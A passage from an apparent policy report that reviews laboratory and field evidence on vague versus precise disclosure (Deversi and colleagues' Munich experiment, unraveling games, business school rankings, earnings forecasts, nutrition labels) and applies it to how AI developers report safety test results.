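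Receivers' guesses about vague messages and silence formed two clusters. Under the flexible rule, one was at the bottom of the interval, where a skeptic would guess, and the other was at the midpoint. The average guess was about a quarter of the way up the interval, but the true number averaged only 13% of the way up. Under the precise rule, receivers guessed about a third of the way up the scale when senders were silent, but the silent senders' true average was a quarter of the way up. Receivers had no trouble with exact numbers.

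Deversi and colleagues classified receivers by their guesses in rounds where they had not been given an exact number. They counted receivers as skeptical if they guessed the midpoint in fewer than 15% of those rounds, and as naive otherwise. Someone who guessed the midpoint only one time in five would therefore count as naive.

By this standard 57% of receivers were skeptical. The main results table supports this figure. Skeptical receivers played 675 rounds and naive ones played 510, which at 15 rounds each is 45 and 34 people. But a footnote gives the share of *naive* receivers as 61.5% under the precise rule and 52.5% under the flexible one. Those percentages correspond to 24 of 39 and 21 of 40 people. The total is 45, the number of skeptics in the table, so the footnote appears to give the skeptics' shares under the wrong label.

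If so, naive receivers made up about 38% of the precise group and 48% of the flexible group. Having fewer naive receivers in the precise group would make the precise rule look better than it is when the two groups' average mistakes are compared. But Deversi and colleagues report that which group had more naive receivers depends on how "naive" is defined, so the difference may not have had much effect.

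### Did precision help?

The simplest test measures how far each of the 1,185 guesses was from the truth, without squaring the distance. After adjusting for the sender's type and the round, guesses were on average 0.061 points closer to the truth under the precise rule (standard error 0.113), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model predicts a larger improvement. If half the receivers are naive, the average distance should fall by 0.21, from about 0.63 to 0.42. The data are compatible with a drop of that size, but also with precision making receivers' guesses somewhat worse.

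An earlier version of *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018) states plainly that "there is no treatment effect on average information transmission in the raw data". The 2021 version also reports the insignificant result, but states in its abstract that the model and experiment "show" that policies imposing precision improve information transmission.

The stronger claim about the average depends on leaving out some of the data. Deversi and colleagues repeated the test with only the 828 rounds, 70% of the total, in which the sender did what the theory predicts. In those rounds, the average mistake was 0.159 points smaller under the precise rule, a statistically significant difference. They chose this restriction after seeing the full results and describe it as testing an "ex-post hypothesis".

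In 12 rounds, 11 of them under the precise rule, a sender with a 5 said nothing. Receivers had no reason to expect a silent sender to have a 5, so they made very large mistakes. Leaving out only those 12 rounds makes the overall effect significant at the 10% level, a weak standard. Deversi and colleagues argue that real companies would seldom make the senders' error because they have more experience and more at stake than laboratory senders.

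That is reasonable for an error, but an AI developer may also withhold a favorable result to protect trade secrets. Its readers would then make the same large mistake as the receivers in those 11 rounds. A precision rule would not make such a developer disclose the result, and would remove the option of disclosing it vaguely.

The restriction also removes rounds in which the flexible rule did less harm than predicted. When a type 2 sender stays silent, a naive receiver guesses 2.5 and is off by 0.5 points. When the sender says "2 to 5", as the theory predicts, the naive receiver guesses 3.5 and is off by 1.5 points. An even draw would have produced almost 200 rounds with a type 2 sender in the full data, but only 68 of the 828 remaining rounds have one. The restricted result is therefore best read as an estimate of the effect of precision when senders are already good at exploiting vagueness.

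The evidence that precision helps naive receivers is stronger. In the full data, which include all the senders, naive receivers' average mistake was 0.252 points smaller under the precise rule, and in the restricted data it was a similar 0.231 points smaller. Skeptical receivers' average mistake in the full data was 0.140 points larger under the precise rule, as the theory predicts, but this difference could be due to chance.

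Sorting people by their guesses and then comparing their mistakes risks some circularity. Deversi and colleagues therefore also sorted them by high school math grade, which the experiment could not have affected. Receivers with weaker grades made mistakes that were 0.343 points smaller under the precise rule, while the rule made almost no difference for those with better grades. However, if people count as naive only when they chose the midpoint at least 30% of the time, the benefit to naive receivers is 0.186 and no longer significant.

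In the restricted data, the precise rule helped mostly with middling companies. Mistakes about type 2 were about half a point smaller under that rule, and mistakes about type 3 were 0.37 points smaller. Mistakes about type 0, the worst company, were 0.19 points larger. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is in the direction the model predicts.

### Learning from feedback

Receivers became less gullible with practice. Under the flexible rule, their average guess about a vague message or silence fell from 32% of the way up the interval in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. Under the precise rule, it fell from 38% to 27%. They still overestimated significantly in every part of the experiment.

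In the first five rounds under the precise rule, type 2 senders disclosed 21% of the time. In the last five, they disclosed 67% of the time, probably because receivers had become more skeptical, which made staying silent less attractive.

Deversi and colleagues suggest that naive receivers might learn faster under the flexible rule, because companies deceive them more often, giving them more chances to learn. The advantage of precision might then shrink over time. Their data show a small difference in that direction, but they say the experiment was not well suited to detecting it.

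Readers of AI safety reports have much less opportunity to learn than the experiment's participants, because nobody shows them the true risk afterwards. If a developer calls the chance of a catastrophe "low" and none happens, readers learn little about whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50, since a catastrophe was unlikely either way. The experiment's early rounds may therefore be a better guide to these readers than the later ones. In the first five rounds, mistakes across all senders were 0.115 points smaller under the precise rule, but the difference was again not statistically significant.

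### "At most 5%" can be a vague message

This experiment compared intervals with exact figures. All of its vague messages were numeric, and nobody had to interpret words like "low" or "unlikely", so it is not evidence that developers should replace adjectives with numbers.

Many numeric claims about safety are intervals of this kind. The best possible risk is zero, so "the risk is at most 5%" covers everything from 5% to the best possible result, as "2 to 5" does in the game. The 2018 paper illustrates the same point with a drug company whose product causes hair loss in 9% of the people in a study. The company might write that "less than 10 percent" or "a small minority" of participants lost hair, and Deversi and colleagues count both as vague.

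In the earlier version of the test, Heron failed in 38 of 400 attempts, a rate of 9.5%. If the company writes "Heron failed in at most 9.5% of attempts", a skeptical reader concludes that it failed in 9.5%. The naive reader in the disclosure model takes the midpoint between 0 and 9.5% and believes the rate is 4.75%, half the real figure. The company's sentence is true and verifiable, and it gives a number with a decimal place, but it misleads the naive reader in a way that "38 failures in 400 attempts" would not.

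A bound at least gives skeptics a definite worst case, which an adjective does not. If a developer replaces "very low" with "at most 1%", skeptics may therefore benefit more than naive readers, the reverse of the Munich result. This is a guess, because the experiment had no condition with adjectives. It measured the step from the flexible rule to the precise one, whereas a rule that only requires numeric bounds would move companies from words to the flexible rule. The estimate of 0.252 for naive receivers therefore does not measure the effect of replacing words with bounds.

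It also matters who chooses the bound. In the flexible game, each company picks its own, so skeptics can work out the company's exact quality. A claim such as "below our threshold" uses a fixed bound instead. Deversi and colleagues did not study fixed bounds, but one can apply the same arithmetic to them.

Suppose a company may say only "at least 3" or nothing, and half the receivers are naive. Types 3 to 5 all say "at least 3", and everyone guesses 4. Types 0 to 2 say nothing, and naive receivers guess 2.5 while skeptics guess 1. The mean squared error is about 1.79 for naive receivers and 0.67 for skeptics, or 1.23 on average. This is worse than either of the other rules, mainly because skeptics can no longer tell a company that barely passed from one that passed easily.

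If companies may also state their exact quality, types 2, 4 and 5 do so, and the average error falls to 0.83. Only type 3, which barely passes, still says "at least 3", because naive receivers will mistake it for a 4. So if a developer could have published the count but says only "below our threshold", readers should suspect that the result was close to the limit.

### What the laboratory left out

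Senders in the experiment knew their number exactly. An AI developer may know how many of its tests failed, but it doesn't know the probability that its model will cause a disaster. Deversi and colleagues acknowledge that organizations sometimes use vague language to express real uncertainty, and that forcing them to be precise in those cases would make receivers too confident. Hagenbach and Koessler's model allows for senders who don't know the truth, and they do better under the precise rule.

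Participants in the Munich experiment could not lie, so receivers were right to believe every exact number. The experiment therefore does not show how receivers would treat a number that might be invented. If AI developers had to be precise but nobody checked their reports, they might give exact numbers that are false.

Each sender also had only one fact to report. A developer has hundreds and can report the favorable ones exactly while omitting others, as Heron's developer did when it left out the two chemists. A precision rule that applies only to what a company chooses to publish would allow this.

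Deversi and colleagues recognize that silence is a problem. They think the law should require both disclosure and precise language where it can compel disclosure without causing other problems. Where compulsion would be unfair or impractical, they defend the weaker rule, which lets companies say nothing but requires precision from those that disclose. In the hair loss example, a regulator may not be able to tell whether a silent company hid its study or never ran one, but anyone can see that "less than 10 percent" is vague. The same argument applies to AI developers' tests.

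The flexible rule would still have an advantage if expert readers matter most, since experts can see through vagueness and learn more when companies disclose more often. Deversi and colleagues give the example of scientific papers, where society might care more about informing expert referees than the general public. For AI safety reports, the expert readers could be officials and outside reviewers.

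In the earlier calculation, with half the receivers naive, the precise rule lowers a naive receiver's squared error by 0.875 and raises a skeptic's by 0.083. The flexible rule would therefore be better only if a skeptic's error mattered more than ten times as much as a naive receiver's. Errors by an official who can stop a release might matter that much, but they would favor the flexible rule only if the official is skeptical.

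Smaller errors are not always better for everyone. In a separate model, Ispano and Schwardmann found that when companies compete, naive customers who overrate a poor product can push down the price of a good one. Overrating the safety of a dangerous AI model has no obvious comparable benefit. Deversi and colleagues also note that flexible language could do more harm than their data suggest. Daylian Cain and colleagues reported in 2005 that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest sometimes gave more biased advice, because the disclosure made them feel entitled to. The flexible rule produces more disclosures, so it might encourage more of this behavior.

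Finally, the computer gave senders their information, whereas a developer has to decide which tests to run. Deversi and colleagues suspect that companies would gather less information under a precision rule, because they could no longer use the results to make themselves look good. A developer that expects a bad result might not run the test if anything it published about the result had to include the exact figure.

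## What do other disclosure experiments show?

Under the precise rule in the Munich experiment, senders could only prove a number or say nothing. Other experiments use this game or close variants, and vary how many senders compete, how many facts each sender has, how hard the message is to read and whether anyone can check it.

### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play the simple game with whole numbers from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5 and about 57 if the guess was 3, but lost about 29 if it was 1. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence. Senders expected this, and their beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average.

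Three later experiments used nearly the same game, without feedback, as the baseline for testing something else. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, and Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, ran theirs in Nottingham, the first with one receiver per sender and the second with two. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran theirs at the University of Maryland. The baselines came out much alike:

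| | Nottingham, one receiver | Nottingham, two receivers | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who revealed a 1 | 7% | 8% | 6% |
| Senders who revealed a 2 | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Senders who revealed a 3 | 71% | 63% | 73% |
| Senders who revealed a 4 | 91% | 84% | 92% |
| Senders who revealed a 5 | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| Average guess about a hidden number | 2.29 | 2.26 | 2.25 |

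(The average hidden number for Maryland follows from the disclosure rates.)

Receivers who ignored the senders' motives would have guessed that a hidden number was 3. Fully skeptical receivers would have guessed 1, which was too low because senders also hid many 2s and some 3s. The hidden numbers actually averaged a little under 2, and receivers' guesses fell roughly two thirds of the way from 3 to that average. Their guesses were still high enough that a sender with a 2 did better by staying silent. Senders with a 3 would have done better by disclosing, but around three in ten did not. Montero and Sheth attribute part of the incomplete unraveling to senders, since those with middling numbers would have gained by disclosing more often.

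Sheth also asked receivers how often they thought senders revealed each number. In the baseline, their answers implied that hidden numbers averaged 1.99, fairly close to the true 1.85, yet they guessed 2.29. Most of their error came from failing to apply their own beliefs about senders. This suggests that it might not be enough to tell readers of safety reports that developers tend to leave out bad results. Many may already know this and still not adjust their estimate of the risk.

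Montero and Sheth tested two changes that might have made receivers more skeptical, with 303 participants across three groups. In one group, the two receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing. In another, the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a food hygiene rating, a familiar situation for students in England, where displaying the rating was voluntary. Neither change made a significant difference. The average guess about a hidden number was 2.26 in the baseline, 2.23 with chat and 2.19 with the restaurant story, and receivers guessed too high in all three groups. Receivers sent messages in only 44% of the rounds in which they could, which weakens the evidence from the chat group. The restaurant result is more discouraging, because it suggests that people don't fail at this task only because the laboratory version is so abstract.

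According to Farina and Leccese, disclosure in the experiment by Jin and colleagues was nearly complete when players learned the result of each round and also switched between the roles of sender and receiver. Someone who has been a sender knows why senders stay silent. The closest equivalent among readers of safety reports may be people who have worked for an AI developer.

### Competition between senders

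Companies might disclose more if customers could go elsewhere. Sheth tested this by giving each receiver two senders, each with a separate number. The receiver guessed both numbers and named a preferred sender. The computer then paid only one of the senders, with a 75% chance of choosing the preferred one.

Senders disclosed more often when they competed. They revealed a 2 in 41% of cases, up from 25% without competition, a 3 in 85%, up from 71%, and a 4 in 98%, up from 91%. In 74 of the 78 rounds in which one sender revealed a 2 and the other stayed silent, the receiver preferred the sender who revealed it.

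Receivers did not become more skeptical, although they could now compare a sender who disclosed with one who did not. On average they guessed 2.23 for a hidden number, about the same as before, while the true average fell to 1.62 because senders now hid fewer of the higher numbers. Receivers still earned more because they had to guess less often. The gain was only marginally significant when Sheth gave both senders equal weight to remove the advantage of being able to choose between them.

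It is unclear whether AI developers would respond in the same way. Sheth paid receivers for accurate guesses about the sender the computer picked, so receivers had reason to prefer senders who revealed a number, even a bad one. People choosing an AI model want a good model, and they may prefer a silent developer to one that admits to a serious weakness. A large customer could create the same pressure to disclose by refusing to buy from developers that do not publish certain results. This would work even if the customer were bad at judging what a developer's silence implies.

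### Hiding one of two numbers

Silence about one fact should be more suspicious when the sender has disclosed another. Farina and Leccese tested this with 120 students, who played 50 rounds. Half played the baseline game. In the other half, each sender had two independent numbers from 1 to 5 and could reveal both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed both. In theory, a sender who reveals only one number must be hiding a 1.

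Senders with two numbers disclosed more bad news, revealing 33% of their 1s and 2s compared with 16.5% in the baseline. In the final 20 rounds, Farina and Leccese asked senders what they expected receivers to guess. Senders expected an average guess of 1.97 if they hid both numbers and 1.75 if they hid only one, so they thought revealing one number would draw attention to the other.

Receivers in the two-number game guessed 2.58 on average for hidden numbers, compared with 2.25 in the baseline, and they did not become more skeptical when the sender had revealed one number. Farina and Leccese describe the guesses in both groups as close to 3, but the baseline average of 2.25 is nearer to the true average of 1.79 than to 3. The disclosure rates in the two-number game imply a true average of 1.87, so receivers overrated hidden numbers by about 0.7 points, compared with about 0.5 in the baseline.

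Receivers' overall optimism therefore did not fall in either experiment when senders disclosed more. Assuming receivers read every revealed number correctly, they overrated all numbers, revealed and hidden, by an average of about 0.20 points in the baseline and 0.25 with two numbers. The same calculation for Sheth's experiment gives 0.18 without competition and 0.22 with it. Both increases are small and may be due to chance.

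Senders revealed exactly one number in 37% of rounds, and in 78% of those rounds it was the higher one. The AI developer in the earlier example did the same when it published Heron's 400 typed requests and left out the two chemists. The students had an easier task than readers of that report, because they knew there were two numbers and saw "No message" in place of the second. A safety report has no such blank unless a safety framework lists the tests in advance, and the Maryland receivers were too optimistic even when they saw a blank.

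### Exact messages that are hard to read

A sender who must disclose everything can still make the message difficult to understand. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) required senders to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but let them choose how to present it. Senders could show anything from the number itself to 20 numbers that added up to it. Even the complex reports were true, and anyone with enough time could check them. They were also perfectly precise by the definitions used earlier, because each ruled out every number but one.

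Senders used five or fewer numbers in less than half of their reports, and mostly used 15 or more in the rest. Those with an 8 or above tended toward simple reports, those with a 3 or below tended toward complex ones, and those in between used high complexity about a third of the time. If receivers had taken complexity as a bad sign, unraveling would have left only senders with the worst number using it. But receivers guessed too high, so hiding low and middling numbers this way was profitable.

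Receivers made two mistakes. About 13% of participants were naive about senders and overestimated the average number behind a complex report, while 34% were overconfident and overestimated how well they had done on an arithmetic test.

Overconfidence matters because people should doubt a high answer to a hard sum. Imagine 100 complex reports, of which 90 add up to 3 and 10 add up to 7. A receiver adds correctly 80% of the time and otherwise mistakes one number for the other. The receiver will get 7 for 8 of the real 7s and 18 of the 3s, so an answer of 7 is right only 8 times in 26. Someone who trusts their arithmetic will guess 7 whenever they calculate 7, even if they know that complex reports usually hide low numbers.

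Jin and colleagues built a statistical model of the receivers to test whether these mistakes could explain the guesses. Adding naive receivers improved the model's predictions, but it reproduced the overly high guesses about middling numbers only when it also included overconfidence. Complex disclosure continued to mislead receivers when players got feedback after every round, whereas feedback had made silence less misleading.

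This is a problem for any rule that only demands exact figures. General Electric's annual filing for 2014 was 257 pages long, and some system cards also run past 200. A developer may need many pages to describe its tests properly, so length alone is not evidence of bad intentions. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, complexity served only to confuse, but in a real report it is difficult to tell confusing complexity from necessary detail. Still, a reader who works through dozens of tables and concludes that a model is safe should consider how likely they are to have misread them. A developer could put the few most important figures in one place, as the simplest report in the experiment did.

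### Readers who prefer one answer

Receivers in these games had only a financial reason to care what the number was. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, gave some receivers a personal reason as well. Their participants first took a 15-puzzle intelligence test. In half of the groups, the secret number was the receiver's rank against four other test-takers, from 1 (best) to 5, and in the other half it was a meaningless rank. Senders in all groups saw only the number and could send any unbroken range that contained it, as in Munich under the flexible rule.

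Hagenbach and Saucet also varied the senders' incentives. Some senders earned more if the receiver guessed a rank close to 1. Such a sender might say "1 to 4" when the rank was 4, and a skeptical receiver would conclude that it was 4. When the number was an intelligence rank, a skeptical receiver had to accept an unflattering result. Other senders earned more if the receiver guessed a rank close to 5, so the skeptical conclusion about intelligence was flattering.

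The analysis covers 200 receivers, who each played 10 rounds without feedback. It scores each guess about a vague message from 1, for the skeptic's answer, to 0, for the opposite end of the range. When the skeptic's answer was a low rank, guesses averaged about 0.58 for meaningless ranks and 0.47 for intelligence ranks. Receivers were least skeptical when the message implied that they had come fourth or fifth. When the skeptic's answer was a high rank, guesses averaged 0.64 for meaningless ranks and 0.69 for intelligence ranks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Receivers were therefore less skeptical when they disliked the conclusion, but not clearly more skeptical when they liked it.

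People who rely on an AI model at work, or own shares in the company that makes it, would presumably prefer its risks to be low, and the developer wants them to believe that they are. Receivers in this experiment were less skeptical when the sender wanted them to believe what they already hoped was true. Wanting a product to be safe is different from wanting to be clever, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for AI risks. Receivers had little room for wishful reading when messages were exact. They guessed the exact number they saw 92% of the time, and Hagenbach and Saucet found no sign that the exceptions leaned toward flattering ranks.

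Skepticism also rose with receivers' puzzle-solving ability, which confirmed a 2020 finding by Li and Schipper. Their experiment also allowed vague messages, and many of their participants reached the full disclosure that theory predicts. Hagenbach and Saucet cite a 2018 experiment by Hagenbach and Perez-Richet in which receivers managed to be skeptical even when the sender did not simply want the highest possible guess. That result is encouraging for readers of AI reports, since developers want their models to look capable as well as safe.

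### When nobody can check the message

In the experiments described so far, senders had to tell the truth. When senders can lie, vagueness can have the opposite effect. In a 2022 experiment with unverifiable messages, Daniel Wood found that communication was more accurate overall when senders could choose vague messages as well as precise ones.

Suppose a sender has a 3 and wants the receiver to believe it is a 5. If only exact messages are available, the sender must either say "3" or lie outright. Many people dislike lying but are willing to mislead without lying, so if vague messages are also available, some of them will say "3 to 5", which is true, instead of "5". Fewer of the people who say "5" are then lying, so receivers can put more trust in exact messages.

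In the Munich game, the same sender could not have said "5". Vagueness could only replace silence or an honest "3", so receivers often lost information when senders chose it. Whether vagueness helps or hurts therefore depends partly on what the sender would have said otherwise. Readers could be worse off with a number that nobody can check than with "very low". This is a reason to require evidence along with numbers, not to leave checkable test results vague.

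Other experiments fit this explanation. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) note from earlier work that senders in cheap-talk games are often more truthful than theory predicts, while senders of verifiable information typically reveal less than it predicts. Their own experiment put both kinds of message into one game and also let senders commit in advance to a rule for reporting.

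The game uses three balls, two blue and one red. The computer draws one, and the receiver earns money for guessing its color. The sender earns money whenever the receiver guesses red. With no information, the receiver should guess blue. If the sender can lie but must first announce a reporting rule and stick to it, the best rule for the sender is to say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. A ball that the sender calls red is then equally likely to be either color, so the receiver loses nothing by guessing red. If receivers guess red whenever the sender says "red", they will guess red two thirds of the time, although only a third of the balls are red.

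If the sender cannot lie, it can achieve the same effect by staying silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, and revealing the rest. Without commitment this rule would fail, because a sender who saw a red ball would want to prove it. Commitment should therefore reduce the information that receivers get from verifiable messages and increase what they get from unverifiable ones, which would otherwise be uninformative.

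Fréchette and colleagues varied how binding the sender's commitment was. The sender announced a rule and then, with a probability that both players knew, got a chance to change the message secretly after seeing the ball. The effects went in the predicted direction whether or not senders could lie, but they were smaller than predicted. With full commitment, theory says that receivers should learn equally much in both cases, yet they learned a lot more when senders could not lie. Fréchette and colleagues think this is mainly because people make mistakes. Senders who cannot lie tend to err by revealing too much, whereas the mistakes of senders who can lie make their messages less informative.

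A safety framework is a partial commitment of this kind, because the developer can rewrite it. The theory suggests some caution about commitments that developers write for themselves, since a developer could commit to a rule under which readers learn nothing from its silence. The data give a more practical reason to make false statements easy to detect, because doing so increased what receivers learned even where the theory predicted no effect.

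### Choosing an AI product

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested disclosure about AI systems themselves. Participants worked on three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, over 10 rounds. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would cope with new cases. Some groups saw neither score and others saw only the accuracy score, with a low, medium or high share of bad systems. One further group saw both scores, with a high share of bad systems.

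This experiment tested product choice, not judgments of safety reports or catastrophic risk. The researchers decided what to show, so no company could leave out an unfavorable score. The results are about how people use reliable information once they have it.

Without scores, participants used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad, and they learned little from experience. Showing the accuracy score did not change how often they used AI, but it helped them avoid bad systems. This improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it was smaller when bad systems were most common.

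Participants who saw both scores avoided bad systems but often chose not to use good ones. When a system was right 90% of the time, they delegated only about 58% of decisions to it, and so lost around 20% of what they could have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues mention risk aversion as one possible reason. Participants risked only their own earnings, and some reluctance of this kind might be sensible for a dangerous technology, where more is at stake.

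In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who saw both scores in the market with the most bad systems did as well on average as people who saw only accuracy in the market with the fewest. The second score therefore seems to have been valuable where bad systems were common, even though participants did not make full use of it. This result counts against the researchers' suggestion that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than fully detailed reports.

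## What does precise disclosure do in other fields?

In laboratory experiments, senders hid bad numbers and made middling ones look better, and many receivers did not fully account for this. Universities, listed companies and food producers face the same choice with real money at stake, and researchers can often compare what these organisations published with the truth.

### Business schools and their rankings

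The economist's example of a college that ranks tenth and calls itself "top 10" also occurs in practice. For *Strategic Disclosure* (2015), Luca and Smith visited the websites of 240 US business schools in the spring of 2012 and recorded how each presented its rankings on its main pages. Anyone can look up a ranking, so a school that lies about its position is easy to catch.

Of the 240 schools, 65% mentioned a ranking. Of those, 72% left out details that might have mattered to an applicant. A school in 20th place might write "top 20", and the top school in the Northeast might write only "top-ranked". Some schools quoted an old ranking instead of the current one. About one school in eight called itself highly ranked without naming who ranked it.

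The pattern by rank is not the one that unraveling predicts. (The counts follow from the rates that Luca and Smith report.)

| Rank in *U.S. News* | Schools that mentioned a ranking | Of those, schools that left out details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| 11 to 25 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 6 |
| 26 to 50 | 21 of 24 | 16 of 21 |
| 51 to 75 | 22 of 29 | 17 of 22 |
| 76 to 116 | 22 of 33 | 17 of 22 |
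| Unranked | 84 of 128 | 58 of 84 |

The best schools were the least likely to display their rankings, even though they would be expected to disclose first. Luca and Smith explain this with *countersignaling*, an idea that Nick Feltovich, Rick Harbaugh and Ted To modeled in 2002. Applicants already know that Stanford is good, so Stanford can show confidence by not mentioning it. Schools that appeared more often in *The New York Times* were also less likely to display a ranking than schools of similar rank that appeared less often. Luca and Smith write that 1% more mentions lowers the chance of disclosure by 4.1 percentage points, but this overstates the effect. Their coefficient applies to the logarithm of the number of mentions, so doubling the mentions lowers the chance by about 3 points.

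Silence from a famous organization is therefore not always a bad sign, provided that receivers have other evidence about the quality it hasn't disclosed. A well-known AI developer may be famous for its models' capabilities, but readers can infer little from that about how dangerous the models are.

Vague wording was about as common among good schools as among weak ones, so an applicant could not infer much from "top-ranked". An applicant could infer more from which ranking or list a school cited. The *Princeton Review* publishes a list of good business schools in no particular order, and a school gains most from such a list if it would do badly in an ordered one. None of the top 50 schools mentioned the list. Of the 44 schools that did, 39 had no overall rank in *U.S. News*. Describing AI models as "below our threshold" likewise groups them without showing how they compare with each other.

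Schools also had many measures to choose from. Together, the top tens of the five publications that ranked schools overall included 15 schools. Where rankings disagree, a school can cite the one that places it highest, and an AI developer with dozens of benchmarks has at least as much choice.

Luca and Smith can show that vagueness is common even when readers can find the exact figure with a short search. They recorded what schools wrote but not what applicants believed, so they can't show how many people the vagueness misled.

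### Do managers blur bad news on purpose?

Company earnings forecasts are easier to score because investors find out the real figure within months. A manager can predict earnings of 52 cents a share or of 45 to 60 cents. Earlier researchers found that forecasts of bad news are less precise than other forecasts, and some finance chiefs admitted in a survey that they are vaguer when the news is bad. The forecasts alone do not prove that managers are vague on purpose, because a company in trouble may know less about its next quarter.

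Li and Zhang (2014), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision*, isolated managers' motive to soften bad news by using an experiment by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Between 2005 and 2007, the SEC lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for a third of the companies in a large stock index, chosen effectively at random. If pessimists can trade more freely, bad news should hurt the share price more, which gives managers more reason to soften it.

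Li and Zhang compared 3,130 quarterly forecasts from 346 of these companies with 6,175 from 711 others, using the two years before and the two years after the change. They measured the width of each forecast range relative to the share price and counted a single figure as having zero width. When the news was bad, the ranges given by companies exposed to short sellers widened relative to the others' by about 17% of the average width. Their good-news forecasts did not change. If the widths are percentages of the share price, as their size suggests, a company with a $30 share price and an average range of 5.5 cents would have widened its range by about a cent.

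The companies did not issue fewer bad-news forecasts. According to Li and Zhang, managers have less freedom to stay silent than to be vague, because silence can lead to lawsuits and damage their reputation. Companies with poor earnings also published annual reports that were about 3% harder to read on a standard readability index and had 13% larger file sizes.

The experiment behind this finding has a poor record. The finding would otherwise be close to ideal evidence that senders choose vagueness to limit the damage from bad news. In *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (2024), Black, Desai and colleagues point out that the old restriction delayed short sales by only minutes. They found no sign that lifting it changed the amount of short selling or the affected companies' share prices. They also found no managers complaining about the change in the press or in letters to the SEC, whereas a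 1993 proposal about stock options drew more than 700 letters of opposition.

Black and colleagues then re-examined four well-known studies, not including Li and Zhang's, that had used the experiment to explain changes in company behavior. None of the main results held up in a larger sample with a consistent method. *The Road to False Positives* (Black and colleagues, 2025) re-examined ten such studies, and again no result held up. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that many results from the experiment disappear after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested on it. More than 80 studies report effects from the experiment. Even if it had affected nothing, about four in every 80 tests would pass the usual 5% standard by chance, and those are more likely to be published.

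Li and Zhang found some evidence for their mechanism, as share prices in the exposed group became more sensitive to bad-news forecasts. But Black and colleagues cite earlier work in which prices did not absorb bad news any faster. The SEC ended the experiment in July 2007 by lifting the restriction for everyone, so the remaining companies should have become just as vague. They did become vaguer, but by much less, and the gap remained. Li and Zhang suggest that the approaching financial crisis weakened managers' usual incentives.

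Managers' forecasts tend to be vaguer when the news is bad, but this experiment only weakly supports the claim that pressure on the share price makes managers vaguer.

### Warnings with names and dates in them

Since 2005 the SEC has required companies to list their main risks in annual reports. Many of these lists read as if any company could have written them. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, used software to measure how often the lists contain specific details such as names, places, dates and amounts. The stock market reacted more strongly to reports with more specific lists, and analysts seemed better able to assess how risky those companies were. Companies with more to lose from informing competitors wrote less specific lists, as the models of costly disclosure predict.

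These are correlations, and a company that writes specifically about its risks may also be easier to understand in other ways. The measure also captures detail, which differs from precision. For example, "Our laboratory at 12 Mill Street may experience incidents in 2027" contains an address and a year but rules out almost nothing.

Generic lists of risks can also be informative. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that companies facing more risk listed more risk factors, and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. An investor can therefore learn something by comparing one company's list with a rival's, which may be the best way to read the 95 pages of risks in Anthropic's stock-market filing.

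Companies have another reason to write long lists of risks. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) argue in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that the required warnings may count as "meaningful cautionary language" under US law, which protects a company if its predictions turn out to be wrong. A rule that only requires warnings can therefore reward companies for warning about everything.

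### When the law requires the number

Food labels are closer to the rule this report discusses, because a law made every producer print a figure. Nutrition labels were voluntary on most US food until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required them. Mathios (*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, 2000) used label information and supermarket scanner data to compare sales of salad dressing before and after the change.

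Before the law required nutrition labels, every low-fat salad dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. Unraveling had therefore begun voluntarily, since the producers with good news all disclosed it, but it then stopped. The unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and shoppers could not tell them apart. Mathios reports that sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly once labels became mandatory.

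The fall in sales is consistent with shoppers having been either sensible or naive. Suppose three unlabeled dressings contain 8, 12 and 16 grams of fat per serving. A sensible shopper who knows the average expects 12 grams from each. When the labels appear, the 16-gram dressing looks worse than before and loses customers, even though the shopper was right on average. A naive shopper who had assumed that unlabeled dressings were as lean as labeled ones would react even more strongly.

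Either way, the law helped most with products whose producers hadn't disclosed voluntarily. If AI developers behave like salad dressing producers, voluntary reports will identify some of the safest models but won't distinguish mediocre models from dangerous ones.

In *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, written for the US Department of Agriculture, Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff note that a mandatory label may at first change what manufacturers produce more than what people buy. A producer that has to print an exact amount, such as "16 grams", may prefer to change the recipe. An AI developer that has to publish a failure rate might similarly fix the failures, though it could also train the model to do well just on the test used to measure that rate.

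### The online MBA that ranked first

Falsifying a published number is easier than improving what it measures. Temple University's business school told *U.S. News* that every new student in its online MBA had submitted an admissions test score, when only about a fifth had. *U.S. News* ranked the program first in the country four years in a row. In 2021 a jury convicted the school's former dean of fraud.

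At least one school besides Temple also distorted the facts. Poets&Quants for Execs' *The Dark Side Of B-School Rankings* describes how *The Kansas City Star* found a pattern of exaggerations and misstatements at the University of Missouri–Kansas City's business school, which was desperate for any ranking.

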